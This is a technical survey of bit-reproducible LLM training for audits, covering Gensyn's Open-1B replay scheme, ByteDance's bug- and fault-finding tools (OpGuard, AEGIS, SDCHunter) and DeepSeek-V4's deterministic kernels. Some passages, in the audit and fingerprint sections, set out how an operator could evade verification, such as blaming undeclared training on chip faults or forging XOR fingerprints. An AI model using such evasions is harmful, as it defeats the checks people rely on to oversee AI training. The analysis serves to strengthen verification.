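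The saved states are 100 steps apart, so an auditor who wants to check step 12,350 first has to replay the 49 steps after checkpoint 12,300. It therefore makes more sense to check a whole stretch between two checkpoints, which would take one H100 about 25 hours, or twice that near the end of the run. There are 810 such stretches, so 810 people with an H100 each could check the entire run within about two days by taking one stretch each.

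Checking only some of the steps is much weaker. A dishonest operator might use undeclared data in a single step, and an auditor who picked 1,000 steps at random would have about a 1.2 percent chance of checking that one. Relying on volunteers also brings back some of the trust that the audit was meant to remove, because the expected hashes are public and a volunteer could report a match without computing anything.

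The published evidence that replay works comes mainly from Gensyn's own cluster. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. Each restarted from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps, and Donaghy and colleagues validated the restarts by comparing the hashes of the repeated steps. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on another method of reproducible training, points out that the Open-1B paper reports no replay on a different number of devices. The claim that one small machine can reproduce the cluster's work therefore rests on the design and the released program, which anyone can try.

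No outsider appears to have published an audit of Open-1B. In mid-November 2026, Gensyn's home page listed none among its recent news and research. This is weak evidence, because those short lists also left out the Open-1B paper. People may have checked training steps without writing about it.

### What reproducibility cost

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with an ordinary PyTorch version of the same model, using the same data and batch size. The speeds in the table are in tokens per second and exclude hashing. The last column gives the time that the fixed-order sum between nodes took relative to NCCL in a separate test.

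| Nodes | PyTorch, 16-bit | RepOps, 16-bit | RepOps, 8-bit | Slowdown, 8-bit RepOps against PyTorch | Time for the sum between nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 23,600 | 42,100 | 6.8× | – |
| 2 | 534,000 | 46,800 | 82,700 | 6.5× | 1.13× |
| 4 | 923,000 | 91,800 | 159,700 | 5.8× | 1.59× |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 129,100 | 217,500 | 5.2× | 3.54× |

The released run used about 5 percent of the GPUs' theoretical peak, compared with 27 percent for PyTorch on six nodes and 41 percent on one node.

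The 5.2-fold slowdown probably understates how much slower RepOps is than PyTorch. The ratio shrinks as nodes are added because PyTorch computes faster and so spends a larger share of its time waiting for the network, which was slow on this cluster. On a better network, the ratio would probably stay closer to 6.8. The comparison also uses 8-bit training for RepOps and 16-bit training for PyTorch, although an operator who didn't care about reproducibility could use lower precision too. With both in 16 bits, RepOps was 12.2 times slower on one node and 8.8 times slower on six.

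A typical step of the real run took 28 seconds, whereas PyTorch would have needed about 4. Hashing took 6 of the 28 seconds, and the sum between nodes took 2.6. Most of the remaining 19 or so went into computing the gradients.

Hashing is the overhead that Donaghy and colleagues most expect to remove. Copying the state from the GPUs to the host processor and hashing it there added about five and a half days over the whole run. They plan to hash on the GPUs instead, which should nearly eliminate this delay. They class hashing as auditing overhead because the run would repeat exactly without it, but auditors would then have nothing to compare between checkpoints.

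Summing gradients between nodes takes extra time partly because of the cluster's size. Pairing works best when the number of nodes is a power of two, and six nodes need extra rounds of communication. Some of the extra time would remain even with a power of two, because each node sends its whole gradient in every round and larger clusters need more rounds, while NCCL's usual method takes about the same time at any size.

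Donaghy and colleagues name hashing as the largest target for improvement, but a run without it would still be five times slower than PyTorch. Most of the slowdown comes from the kernels. Part of it is inherent in the approach, since a fixed order and the rule of the least capable machine both prevent faster ways of doing the same operation. It is unclear how much speed a better implementation could recover, because Donaghy and colleagues mention further room for optimization without estimating it.

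Other projects suggest that the overhead can be much smaller under different conditions. In Rhyner and colleagues' comparison of published systems, a deterministic mode in NVIDIA's Megatron Core training software adds only 2 percent overhead, but it repeats a run only on the same kind of hardware with the work divided the same way. *Hawkeye* leaves the operator's matrix multiplications at full speed because the auditor does the extra work of imitating the GPU.

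CertiSum itself is the closest rival to RepOps. It trains in a 4-bit format in which blocks of 32 numbers share a scale, and it takes advantage of how little information those numbers contain. A GPU typically adds up their products in a 32-bit format with 24 significant bits. Suppose that aₖ and bₖ are the numbers the GPU multiplies, written as whole multiples of a common unit. If

Σ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

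then, apart from extremely large or small numbers, which CertiSum checks separately, no partial sum ever needs rounding, and every order of addition gives the same bits. Computing this total exactly would take as long as the multiplication itself. CertiSum instead uses quick upper bounds, such as the sum of all |aₖ| times the largest |bₖ|, and recomputes a result in wider arithmetic only where the bounds are too high. It skips the check for attention and for most weight gradients, which rarely pass, and computes those exactly from the start.

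With this method, Rhyner and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs and got identical bits throughout. With the vendors' ordinary software, the losses differed from the first step. On AMD GPUs, at the larger input sizes they tested, exact 4-bit training took 12 to 61 percent longer than the same training without exactness, but was still at least as fast as 16-bit training. This is good evidence that reproducibility across hardware doesn't require most of Open-1B's slowdown. However, the test lasted 200 steps, each on a single text of 4,096 tokens. Both GPU types also have built-in support for the 4-bit format, whereas an auditor with a laptop would need to emulate it exactly, and nobody has timed that.

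Open-1B was also a worse model than the PyTorch version. After 400 billion tokens, its training loss was about 0.2 nats higher, which means it gave the correct next token about 18 percent less probability on average. Donaghy and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's loss on text kept out of training, and on that curve, lowering the loss by 0.2 nats would take about five times as many tokens. The two versions differ in both precision and reproducibility. Open-1B's 8-bit format is the likelier cause of the gap, since changing the order of additions affects only the last digits. However, Gensyn chose that format because the slowdown would have made reproducible 16-bit training take too long.

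### A closed library and a small model

RepOps is proprietary, which is at odds with Open-1B's purpose of letting outsiders check everything. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) argues that even the most open AI releases disclose all their ingredients without letting anyone rebuild the same weights. Open-1B has nearly the opposite problem, because others can rebuild its weights but RepOps, one of its ingredients, is closed. Hatta bases the argument on reproducible builds in ordinary software, where anyone who starts from the same source code and tools gets an identical program, so a tampered build machine can be detected because its output differs.

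That protection is weaker if everyone has to use the same closed tool. A mistake or a deliberate change in RepOps would affect the cluster and the auditor alike, and the hashes would still match. Auditors can limit the risk by running individual operations in other software and comparing the results, which should agree except in the last digits. This would catch a crude alteration but could miss one that affects only rare inputs.

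*RepDL* (Xie, Zhang and Chen, 2025), a Microsoft Research project, is an open library with the same aim. It gets identical bits on different platforms by requiring correct rounding and a fixed order of operations. Correct rounding helps auditing because each operation then has only one right answer, and anyone can write an independent version from the definition. But Microsoft's *RepDL* page describes the code as research for academic and non-production purposes, and Rhyner and colleagues' comparison gives no speed figure for it.

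The other objection is that Open-1B is small. It averages 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. OLMo 2 1B was trained on ten times as many tokens, and Donaghy and colleagues say the overhead kept them from using as many. Even openly developed models are now far larger. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) describes a 67-billion-parameter model from the Marin project that was trained on 10 trillion tokens, 25 times as many as Open-1B, and puts it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of its size.

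Extending the method to that scale would take more than faster kernels. The replay is simple because each GPU ran its own windows through the whole model, and only the gradients had to be added across GPUs. Operators of larger models often split single matrix multiplications, or the attention over one long text, among several GPUs. Each split creates more sums whose order an auditor has to reproduce, which Open-1B doesn't address. CertiSum avoids this problem because its sums are exact in any order. Rhyner and colleagues changed the number of GPUs and the division of work among them four times during a 200-step run, and the weights stayed identical to those from a single GPU.

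An auditor's device also has to hold the model. Open-1B stores ten bytes of weights and optimizer memory per parameter, or about 16 GB, which fits on a good consumer GPU. The 810 checkpoints take up about 13 TB. Both figures grow in proportion to the model's size. At ten bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need 10 TB for its weights and optimizer memory, far more than any single GPU can hold.

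## ByteDance: comparing production training runs bit by bit

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, already replays parts of its own training runs and compares them bit for bit to find bugs and broken hardware, on clusters of up to about 10,000 GPUs. Its engineers and collaborators at several universities described the tools in four papers between October 2025 and July 2026. The papers show how often an honest operator's run fails to repeat, and why, though they aren't about audits.

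### Why a loss curve is poor evidence

Engineers who suspect a problem in a training run usually start a trusted second run from the same checkpoint, perhaps with older software. They compare the two loss curves, which show how badly each model predicted its training text at every step. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao et al., 2026) explains why this often fails. Each loss value combines the results of millions of operations, so an error in a few numbers barely changes it. By the time the curves visibly separate, the error may have spread to most of the GPUs. Harmless rounding differences also separate the curves, and even a clear gap doesn't show which operation went wrong.

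Engineers could learn more by comparing the tensors (the tables of numbers that pass from one operation to the next), but they would need to know how much difference to tolerate. A difference of 0.0001 may be harmless in the scores a model uses to pick its next token but a serious bug in a constant that scales a whole layer. OpGuard, Zhou and colleagues' debugging system, therefore requires every bit to match.

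They tested this choice on 20 bugs from ByteDance's production runs. When they switched off OpGuard's determinism settings and accepted differences of up to 0.00001, it identified the right operation for only 10 bugs. Raising the tolerance to 0.001 reduced that to 7.

### Finding the first mismatch

Two programs that train the same model rarely run the same GPU operations. One may fuse two kernels into one, or recompute a tensor that the other kept in memory. OpGuard therefore compares the programs at operations named in the model's own code, such as a normalization or an attention block. Every correct implementation has to produce the outputs of these operations and pass them on, however it computes the steps in between.

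OpGuard first runs both programs for a few steps, traces which lines of model code start work on the GPU, and keeps those that both programs share. During the full run, it computes a 32-bit fingerprint of each tensor that enters or leaves these operations, and logs it with the operation's name, the tensor's shape, the GPU and the time. Saving the tensors themselves would have made training about 3,000 times slower.

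The two logs still don't line up entry by entry, because a GPU works on several things at once and can finish them in a different order each time. OpGuard uses entries that it can identify with certainty in both logs as anchors. Between anchors, it pairs the remaining entries in order, leaving a gap where an entry appears in only one log. It then checks the pairs from the beginning until two fingerprints differ, compares the full tensors to confirm the mismatch, and shows the engineers the operation, the GPU and the line of code. Later mismatches matter less because they may only be consequences of the first.

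Verde's referee also looks for the first disagreement, but it has to get the evidence from providers who don't trust each other, whereas ByteDance has both logs and can read them from the start.

### What OpGuard fixes and what it leaves visible

Google engineered the training of PaLM, its 2022 large language model, so that resuming from any checkpoint gave identical bits. OpGuard controls less. It fixes the sources of variation unrelated to whether the program is correct, including the order of addition in collectives (the operations that combine data from many GPUs), and deliberately leaves the other sources alone.

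| Source of variation | What OpGuard does | What a remaining difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers and data order | Fixes the seeds and the position in the data | The data or settings differ |
| Library kernels | Turns on deterministic modes and fixes the choice of kernel | Versions or settings differ, or the library has a bug |
| Collectives | Fixes the method and the network layout | A faulty chip, if the inputs and kernels are identical |
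| Custom kernels and thread timing | Leaves them alone | A bug, such as a race |

A race is a bug in which two threads use the same memory without waiting for each other, so the result depends on which thread gets there first. Zhou and colleagues hold that a correct kernel gives the same bits however the GPU schedules its threads. A custom kernel that uses atomic additions would count as faulty under this strict standard, even though it may be just as accurate in every order.

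For an auditor, the first three rows list what the log has to contain. The fourth is a reason a run may not replay even with a complete log.

OpGuard can also compare runs that split their matrix multiplications among different numbers of GPUs, which Open-1B's method doesn't cover. In a special mode, each GPU does the whole multiplication instead of its share, so the split no longer affects the order of addition. Engineers can use this mode if they start both runs in it, but an auditor can't use it to replay a finished run, because the original GPUs split the work and rounded accordingly.

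### A race in the embedding kernel

Zhou and colleagues' most detailed case is about a text-and-image model that ByteDance was training on about a thousand GPUs. The model's embedding table has a row of numbers for every token. In the backward pass, a kernel computes how each row should change, and PyTorch's kernel for this had contained a race condition since 2018. PyTorch uses that kernel only when a GPU has at most 3,072 tokens to look up, and even then the race changed the result only for rare patterns of tokens.

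In step 3,080, the race corrupted a few numbers in one GPU's part of the gradient. The loss for that step was exactly right, because the model had computed it before the backward pass began. The corrupted gradient altered a few rows of the embedding. At step 3,081 the model read those rows, and the loss differed from that of a correct run for the first time. The difference was 0.00001 on a value between 4 and 5, too small to see on a loss curve. The error then spread to the other GPUs and the later layers.

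Eventually an alert on gradient size went off. Expert developers spent five days repeating the run with different settings and kernels, but made no progress. The symptom appeared at a different step and in a different layer each time, because a race depends on timing. They also searched the forward pass, where the symptom appeared, but the error came from the backward pass of the previous step.

When the same bug appeared in a later run around step 1,535, engineers found it with OpGuard in about 15 minutes. They used an early version that didn't yet cover the backward kernels PyTorch starts automatically, so it pointed to the next operation that read the damaged table. The engineers added one line of code that intervened in the embedding's gradient, which made the runs match again, and then identified the kernel with one more test.

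ByteDance had used the data and settings it intended, but an auditor who replayed step 3,080 would probably have got different weights. Without a tool like OpGuard, the auditor might have spent days wondering whether the operator had cheated.

### OpGuard's record and its cost

ByteDance began piloting OpGuard in August 2025, and more than 15 engineering teams now use it. Zhou and colleagues report that it led engineers to the faulty operation in all 20 production failures on which they tried it. It also succeeded on eight of ten bugs from public projects. In the other two, the runs already differed before the first operation that OpGuard could compare.

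In nine of the 20 production cases, the engineers compared two runs of the same program. These were honest jobs that didn't reliably repeat, so they are the closest thing in the study to failed audits. The causes were races and other nondeterministic kernels, a determinism setting that someone had left off, a change in the network layout and, in two cases, faulty chips.

Eleven of the cases have reliable records of diagnosis time, which ranged from four hours to 14 days by hand and from 5 to 30 minutes with OpGuard. The comparison favors OpGuard because its time starts when an engineer opens the results and excludes the runs that produced them. The engineers also estimated these times themselves. But several of the manual searches took so long that a few extra runs would hardly change the conclusion.

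On a new model, OpGuard typically flags 2 to 10 harmless mismatches, for example in padding that no later operation reads. Engineers write a filter rule for each one, and after that Zhou and colleagues saw no false alarms. In an audit, each rule would be an exception to the requirement that everything match, and the auditor would have to check that the exception is harmless.

OpGuard's overhead depends on how much it checks. Zhou and colleagues measured this overhead on jobs with 8 to 512 GPUs or similar chips, and it barely rose with the size of the job.

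| Mode | What it checks | Training time compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous check for faulty hardware | Data that GPUs exchange | 1.00–1.01× |
| Default for debugging | All operations except a few trusted ones, such as matrix multiplication | 1.25–1.44× |
| Full | Every operation | 1.78–1.94× |

Engineers often replay a failure on fewer machines to save money. One failure from a run on 1,024 machines didn't recur on 512, because the faulty machine wasn't among them. A clean replay on a smaller or different cluster therefore doesn't prove that the original run was free of errors.

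### Chips that compute wrongly

OpGuard's continuous mode has found 21 faulty machines, all of which had passed the chip makers' health checks before training started. In this kind of fault, which engineers call silent data corruption, the chip returns a wrong result and raises no error. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), a study of simulated GPU faults, also lists reports of it from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Google wrote in *Gemini* (2023) that it expected such corruption to affect the training of its largest model every week or two.

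Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, describe AEGIS, a ByteDance system that looks for these faults while training continues. It relies on computing the same thing in two ways. For a matrix multiplication C = AB, adding up each row of C has to give the same totals as multiplying A by the row sums of B:

(AB)**1** = A(B**1**)

Here **1** is a column of ones. The right-hand side takes far less work than the full multiplication. Because of rounding, the two sides agree only approximately, so AEGIS treats a large gap as a possible fault. It saves the relevant rows and columns, recomputes that part of the multiplication when the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports a fault only if the bits differ.

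The other method uses work that training already repeats. To save memory, many programs discard intermediate results in the forward pass and recompute them in the backward pass. If the kernels are deterministic, both results must be identical, so AEGIS compares their fingerprints.

During 35 million GPU-hours of production training, AEGIS found 18 incidents and traced them to 13 faulty GPUs, while slowing training by 0.86 percent. Only three of the 18 had caused a visible failure. The true number of incidents is probably higher, because AEGIS checks only a sample of the matrix multiplications to keep its overhead low. Other tests found one more faulty GPU, whose errors were in a part of the model that AEGIS doesn't cover.

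These faults are hard to reproduce even on the GPU that has them. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and the loss diverged in only one run. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication and repeated that multiplication 920,000 times. Where the correct answer was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. The fault appeared only for certain ranges of input size.

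In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found the same variety. Some gave a wrong result every time they replayed the work that had exposed them. Error rates among the company's defective GPUs were as low as one in 100 million replays. Only a quarter of the faults showed up in testing before the GPUs went into service, and 40 percent appeared after about a year, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to ageing circuits. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective GPUs.

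ByteDance's system, SDCHunter, uses the suspicious job itself as the test. It divides the cluster into two halves, runs both from the same checkpoint on the same data, and compares hashes of the tensors that pass between groups of layers. If the hashes differ and it isn't clear which half is right, SDCHunter uses a third set of machines to decide. It then compares every tensor within the suspect group to find the defective GPU. By the time the paper appeared, SDCHunter had identified 40 defective GPUs.

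This only works if healthy GPUs always produce the same bits from the same inputs, so ByteDance keeps deterministic training enabled in production. Zheng and colleagues found that this changed step time by less than 0.01 percent. The overhead is far lower than Open-1B's because ByteDance compares similar GPUs running the same software and doesn't need the same bits on every kind of processor.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system, ByteRobust, that can find a faulty machine in two rounds of replay. Suppose one of 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. ByteRobust replays a shortened version of the job on six groups of four neighbouring machines, and the group with machines 12 to 15 goes wrong. It then regroups the machines so that those in each group are numbered six apart, and replays the job again. This time the group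 with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 goes wrong. Machine 13 is the only one in both groups, so it is the faulty one.

The two-round replay misses a fault unless it appears in both rounds. A fault that appears in one run out of 50 will appear in both rounds about once in 2,500 attempts. ByteRobust also has a quicker test, in which every machine runs one step of a small model on the same input and must produce the same bits. In 19 large jobs, only 1.23 percent of failures needed the two-round replay. Wan and colleagues mention that engineers also use replay more routinely, sometimes going back a few steps after changing the training code to check that the loss still matches exactly.

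### How many faults to expect in an honest run

The figures from AEGIS allow a rough estimate. Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours come to one per 1.9 million. A 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs takes

10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million GPU-hours

and would therefore have about 11 incidents.

The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. AEGIS found 13 of its 18 incidents in the first half of the deployment and 5 in the second, after ByteDance had removed many of the faulty GPUs. The rate from the first half would give about 16 incidents, and the rate from the second about 6. Meta's Llama 3 training run points to a similar range. Wan and colleagues report that it used 16,384 GPUs for 54 days, and Zheng and colleagues cite a hardware failure every 2.78 hours, with silent corruption causing 1.4 percent of the failures. These figures imply six or seven cases of silent corruption in 21 million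 GPU-hours, counting only those that interrupted the run. An incident can also affect more than one step, because a faulty GPU may err again before anyone removes it.

An auditor's chance of finding such an error depends on the kind of audit. Suppose a run has 80,000 steps, about as many as Open-1B's, and 11 of them contain an uncorrected error. An auditor who replays 1,000 random steps, each from its recorded state, has about a 13 percent chance of replaying at least one of the 11. The other steps will match, because each replay starts from the state the cluster actually had, including the effects of any earlier errors. An auditor who retrains the whole model from the beginning, as Srivastava and colleagues propose, will reach the first error, and nothing after it will match.

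A faulty GPU would have harsher consequences under Verde. An honest provider with one would lose the dispute and could also face the penalty for cheating under Gensyn's production scheme.

### Logging a fault and proving it

The simplest remedy is for the operator to redo a step when it notices an error. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25 percent of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 training run, and 6 percent of those repeats revealed real corruption, which amounts to about one in every 6,700 steps in the run. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026), Altenbernd and Wiesner injected faults into models with up to 1.3 billion parameters and found that recomputing the latest step was effective at limiting the damage.

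If the operator repeats the step before updating the weights, the error never enters the model, and an auditor can replay the run as usual. The log should still include the failed attempt. Otherwise, some GPU time would be unexplained, and operators could pass off undeclared work as failed attempts.

Operators won't catch every error in time. In *TrainSDC* (2026), alarms that trigger a repeat of the computation before the update is applied caught 71 percent of injected faults in one small model and 63 percent in another. If an operator discovers an error thousands of steps later, rerunning those steps may take too much compute. If the operator doesn't rerun them, the error stays in the model's history and the log needs an exception for it.

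A healthy processor can't reproduce a chip error, so a recorder could log the error the way rr logs data from outside the program. It would save the incorrect values the chip produced, along with the step, the operation, the GPU's serial number and a fingerprint of the inputs. The auditor would replay the step up to the error, insert the recorded values and continue. AEGIS already records some of this, including the device, the operation and the rows or columns involved.

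An exception like this also gives operators an obvious way to cheat. An operator who trained on undeclared data for one step could blame the mismatch on a faulty chip. A clean hardware log wouldn't disprove that claim, because Zheng and colleagues found no sign of the faults in memory error counts, temperatures, clock speeds or status registers.

A GPU that passes a test may still be faulty. The manufacturer's diagnostics caught only two of eight GPUs that Lei and colleagues knew to be defective. Another GPU passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later. A mismatch also does not by itself prove that the hardware was at fault, since AEGIS once raised an alarm over a software bug that wrote data to the wrong place in memory.

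The most convincing evidence of a faulty GPU would be the GPU repeating its mistake. ByteDance confirms that a suspect GPU is faulty by repeatedly replaying the recorded work on it and comparing the results with those from healthy hardware. An auditor could do the same if the operator has kept both the GPU and the data, but this is impractical for a GPU that errs only once in 100 million replays.

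The pattern of the error can help in such cases. One faulty GPU in Lei and colleagues' study produced wrong numbers mostly in groups of four, at regular intervals, and all of them came from a single unit on the chip. Undeclared training data would instead change the input to the first layer and then almost everything computed from it. The number of claimed faults also matters. Ten in a 90-day run on 10,000 GPUs would be believable, but 200 would need explaining. The operator would also be more credible if it had committed to the fault report before learning which steps the auditor would check.

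Even so, an operator could alter a few chosen numbers and blame the change on a chip error. The ByteDance papers don't cover this, because they are about finding real faults.

### Fingerprints that an operator could forge

All of these tools serve an operator who wants to find the error. ByteDance does both runs, keeps both logs, chooses the reference and writes the filter rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) instead considers an outside verifier who doesn't trust the developer's account and so reruns random parts of the developer's work.

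OpGuard's fingerprint would be useless in that situation. It cuts a tensor into 32-bit pieces and combines them by XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. Four-bit pieces are enough to show the problem:

0101 XOR 0011 = 0110

0100 XOR 0010 = 0110

In the second line, the last bit of each piece has changed, and the two changes cancel out. Swapping two rows of a tensor doesn't affect the fingerprint either. An operator could hide any change by adjusting one more piece to restore the old fingerprint. A cryptographic hash would prevent this.

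XOR is a sensible choice for debugging. It detects any single flipped bit, and a random error has only about a one in 4 billion chance of leaving the fingerprint unchanged. Zhou and colleagues saw changes cancel out once, in a model that had two identical embedding tables. They decided against a stronger hash because its overhead would have forced them to check fewer operations or disturb the run more. OpGuard's low overhead is therefore not a fair estimate of the overhead of an adversarial audit. Hashing already took about a fifth of Open-1B's step time, and it covered only the state at the end of each step, not the tensors computed during it.

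## DeepSeek-V4: deterministic training at the scale of leading models

The Chinese company DeepSeek wrote the training software for its 2026 model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to produce the same bits every time on the same hardware. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as Open-1B, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, estimates that the model's reasoning trailed the best closed models by three to six months. Determinism is therefore possible at close to the scale of leading models, at least for an operator that designs for it from the start.

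Deterministic training predates DeepSeek-V4; PaLM already had exact restarts in 2022. DeepSeek wanted determinism mainly for debugging, because a sudden jump in the loss is much easier to investigate if it happens again when the same steps are rerun.

### Three sums in the backward pass

DeepSeek attributes most nondeterminism in training to the backward pass, and typically to atomic additions. It rewrote the kernels in three places.

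The first is attention. Each token in a DeepSeek-V4 model attends to a selection of the earlier text, and in the backward pass it contributes to the gradient of everything it attended to. Many later tokens can attend to the same earlier one. A GPU spreads the later tokens over its processing units, and conventional kernels combine the units' contributions by atomic addition. DeepSeek instead gives each unit its own buffer, then adds up the buffers in a fixed order once all the units are done.

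The second is the mixture-of-experts layers. In V4-Pro, each of these layers contains 384 small networks, called experts, and sends each token to six of them. The experts sit on different GPUs, so gradients have to travel between GPUs in the backward pass. If several GPUs write to the same buffer and each takes the next free place, the order of the gradients changes from run to run. For example, if one GPU sends gradients a and b while another sends c and d, the buffer might hold a, c, b, d in one run and c, a, d, b in the next. A kernel that adds them up in buffer order would then get different bits. DeepSeek has each sender put its tokens in a fixed order first and gives each sender a separate area of the receiving buffer, so the buffer always holds a, b, c, d.

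The third is a small matrix multiplication. V4-Pro carries four parallel streams of numbers from layer to layer, and for each token it computes 24 coefficients that control how the streams mix: 4 for the layer's input, 16 for mixing between streams, and 4 for the layer's output. Each coefficient is a sum of 28,672 products. When there are few tokens, computing each sum in one piece would leave part of the GPU idle, so the kernel has to split the sums into pieces and compute them in parallel. DeepSeek's version stores the result of each piece separately, and a second kernel adds them in a fixed order.

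DeepSeek avoids splitting sums in most other matrix multiplications and says its kernels still perform as well as or better than the usual ones in most major cases. The same kernels keep a token's result independent of the rest of the batch, which matters more for serving the model. DeepSeek describes the overall overhead as minimal but gives no figure for deterministic training.

### The price of a fixed order

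Fixing the order can slow a kernel substantially if the rest of the kernel stays the same. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the deterministic mode of FlashAttention-3, a widely used attention kernel, reduces the throughput of the backward pass by up to 37.9 percent.

Most of that loss is time that processing units spend waiting for each other. FlashAttention-3 divides the text into blocks, and every unit adds one part to each block's gradient. The deterministic mode makes the units add their parts in numerical order. If all the units begin with block 0, unit 1 has to wait for unit 0, unit 2 for unit 1, and so on.

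Qiang and colleagues reschedule the work so that the units are ready when their turn comes. For attention in which every token looks at every other, they start each unit on a different block. With four units, the schedule is:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 0 | block 0 | block 1 | block 2 | block 3 |
| Unit 1 | block 1 | block 2 | block 3 | block 0 |
| Unit 2 | block 2 | block 3 | block 0 | block 1 |
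| Unit 3 | block 3 | block 0 | block 1 | block 2 |

No two units work on the same block at the same time. Block 0 always receives its parts from units 0, 3, 2 and 1, in that order, so the result has the same bits on every run. In language models, tokens can't attend to later ones, so some units have much more work than others. For these models, Qiang and colleagues either pair long tasks with short ones or go through the blocks in reverse.

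On NVIDIA's H800 GPUs, the new schedules made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast. If that speedup applied to the case with the 37.9 percent loss, throughput would still be about 20 percent below that of the nondeterministic kernel. But attention is only part of the work, and over a whole block of the model, forward and backward, DASH saved about 5 percent on average. Qiang and colleagues say this agrees with their experience of training on thousands of GPUs. They expect other operations to slow down only slightly when made deterministic, because large training batches contain enough separate sums to keep a GPU busy without splitting any of them. This makes DeepSeek's claim of minimal overhead plausible, though DeepSeek's attention works differently and its separate buffers use extra memory to reduce waiting.

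Operators who don't write their own kernels can use chip makers' deterministic modes. NVIDIA's training library Megatron Core has one, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) cites a post from that year in which NVIDIA presents the mode for large-scale pre-training. Users have to choose a fixed method for combining data across GPUs and forbid nondeterministic kernels. According to NVIDIA's documentation page *bridge.recipes.utils.determinism utils*, the mode also switches off a feature that lets GPUs exchange parts of a split matrix multiplication while they compute, because that feature relies on nondeterministic collectives. The 2 percent overhead that Rhyner and colleagues list for Megatron Core suggests that these restrictions can have little effect on performance.

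AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide to its Primus training software, recommends the deterministic mode for debugging and validation but advises against it for production runs. AMD's example scripts for mixture-of-experts models turn the mode off because it disables kernels needed for speed.

AMD's own implementation of DeepSeek-V4 shows how much determinism depends on individual kernels. The general switches for determinism don't affect the kernels written specially for this model. In a test with eight layers, two of those kernels made repeated runs differ. Both were in the backward pass, one for attention, which used atomic additions, and one for the parallel streams. DeepSeek had rewritten its own kernels in the same two places. The only configuration that AMD measured as reproducible replaces all the special kernels with plain ones, and its attention takes so much memory that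 it works only for short texts. AMD calls it a correctness harness rather than a recipe for training. The test was also fairly lenient because it compared the printed losses of two runs, and ByteDance's embedding bug had corrupted a gradient without changing that step's loss.

An auditor who wants to replay DeepSeek's training therefore needs DeepSeek's kernels. Another correct implementation of the same model would give different bits.

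### Rounding at random, repeatably

One part of DeepSeek's training is deliberately random. GPUs that process different text have to combine their gradients at every step, and the experts' gradients contain a very large amount of data. DeepSeek halves this traffic by rounding the experts' gradients to BF16 before sending them. It uses stochastic rounding, which Open-1B's designers avoided. A gradient of 1.002, for example, lies about a quarter of the way from 1 to the next BF16 number, so it rounds up about a quarter of the time and down to 1 the rest of the time.

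After the exchange, each GPU uses 32-bit arithmetic to add the versions it has received. DeepSeek separated moving the numbers from adding them for accuracy, because adding 16-bit numbers at every stop would accumulate errors. Open-1B's cluster also separated the two steps, but to get the same bits everywhere. The separation suits replay too, since a GPU that holds all the versions can add them in any order the operator chooses.

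To replay the rounding, the auditor has to use the same random number for each gradient. The log can store either the rounding outcomes or the information needed to regenerate them. Storing the outcomes takes one bit per gradient, or about 200 GB per step for a single copy of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Over the whole run, that would total about 70 petabytes (70,000 TB).

Regenerating the numbers requires almost no storage. If the generator is counter-based, like Open-1B's, the log needs only the seed and a rule that assigns a position to each gradient, for instance from the step, GPU, layer and expert. An ordinary generator's output depends on how many numbers it has already produced, so the checkpoint must contain its state on every GPU, and the replay must draw the numbers in the original order. *DeepSeek-V4* does not say which kind DeepSeek used.

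Either way, the log must record how the text was divided among the GPUs. Each GPU rounds its own gradients before they are added together, so an auditor with fewer GPUs has to compute and round each original GPU's gradients separately. Adding the gradients first and rounding once would give a different result.

### Checkpoints for a trillion parameters

The state needed to resume training takes roughly 8 to 12 bytes per parameter. In 32-bit formats, the weight takes four bytes, and each running average the optimizer keeps takes another four. AdamW, the most common optimizer, keeps two such averages, while Muon, which DeepSeek uses for most of its weights, keeps one. A checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model is therefore 8 to 12 terabytes, and a thousand checkpoints take 8 to 12 petabytes.

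Everything else in the log is small by comparison. DeepSeek's largest batches contained 94.4 million tokens, so 33 trillion tokens took at least 350,000 steps. A 32-byte hash for each step adds up to 11 MB. The training text, at four bytes per token, takes 132 TB, about as much as a dozen checkpoints. But hashing the states takes time, as it did for Open-1B. If 384 GPUs share a state of 10 TB, each must hash 26 GB at every step, which is more than Open-1B's entire state.

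Storing fewer checkpoints makes each check more expensive, because the auditor has to start from the last saved state before the disputed step. If a run has N steps, a checkpoint every K steps and S bytes per checkpoint, then

storage = S × N / K

average replay = (K + 1) / 2 steps

Halving the storage therefore roughly doubles the replay.

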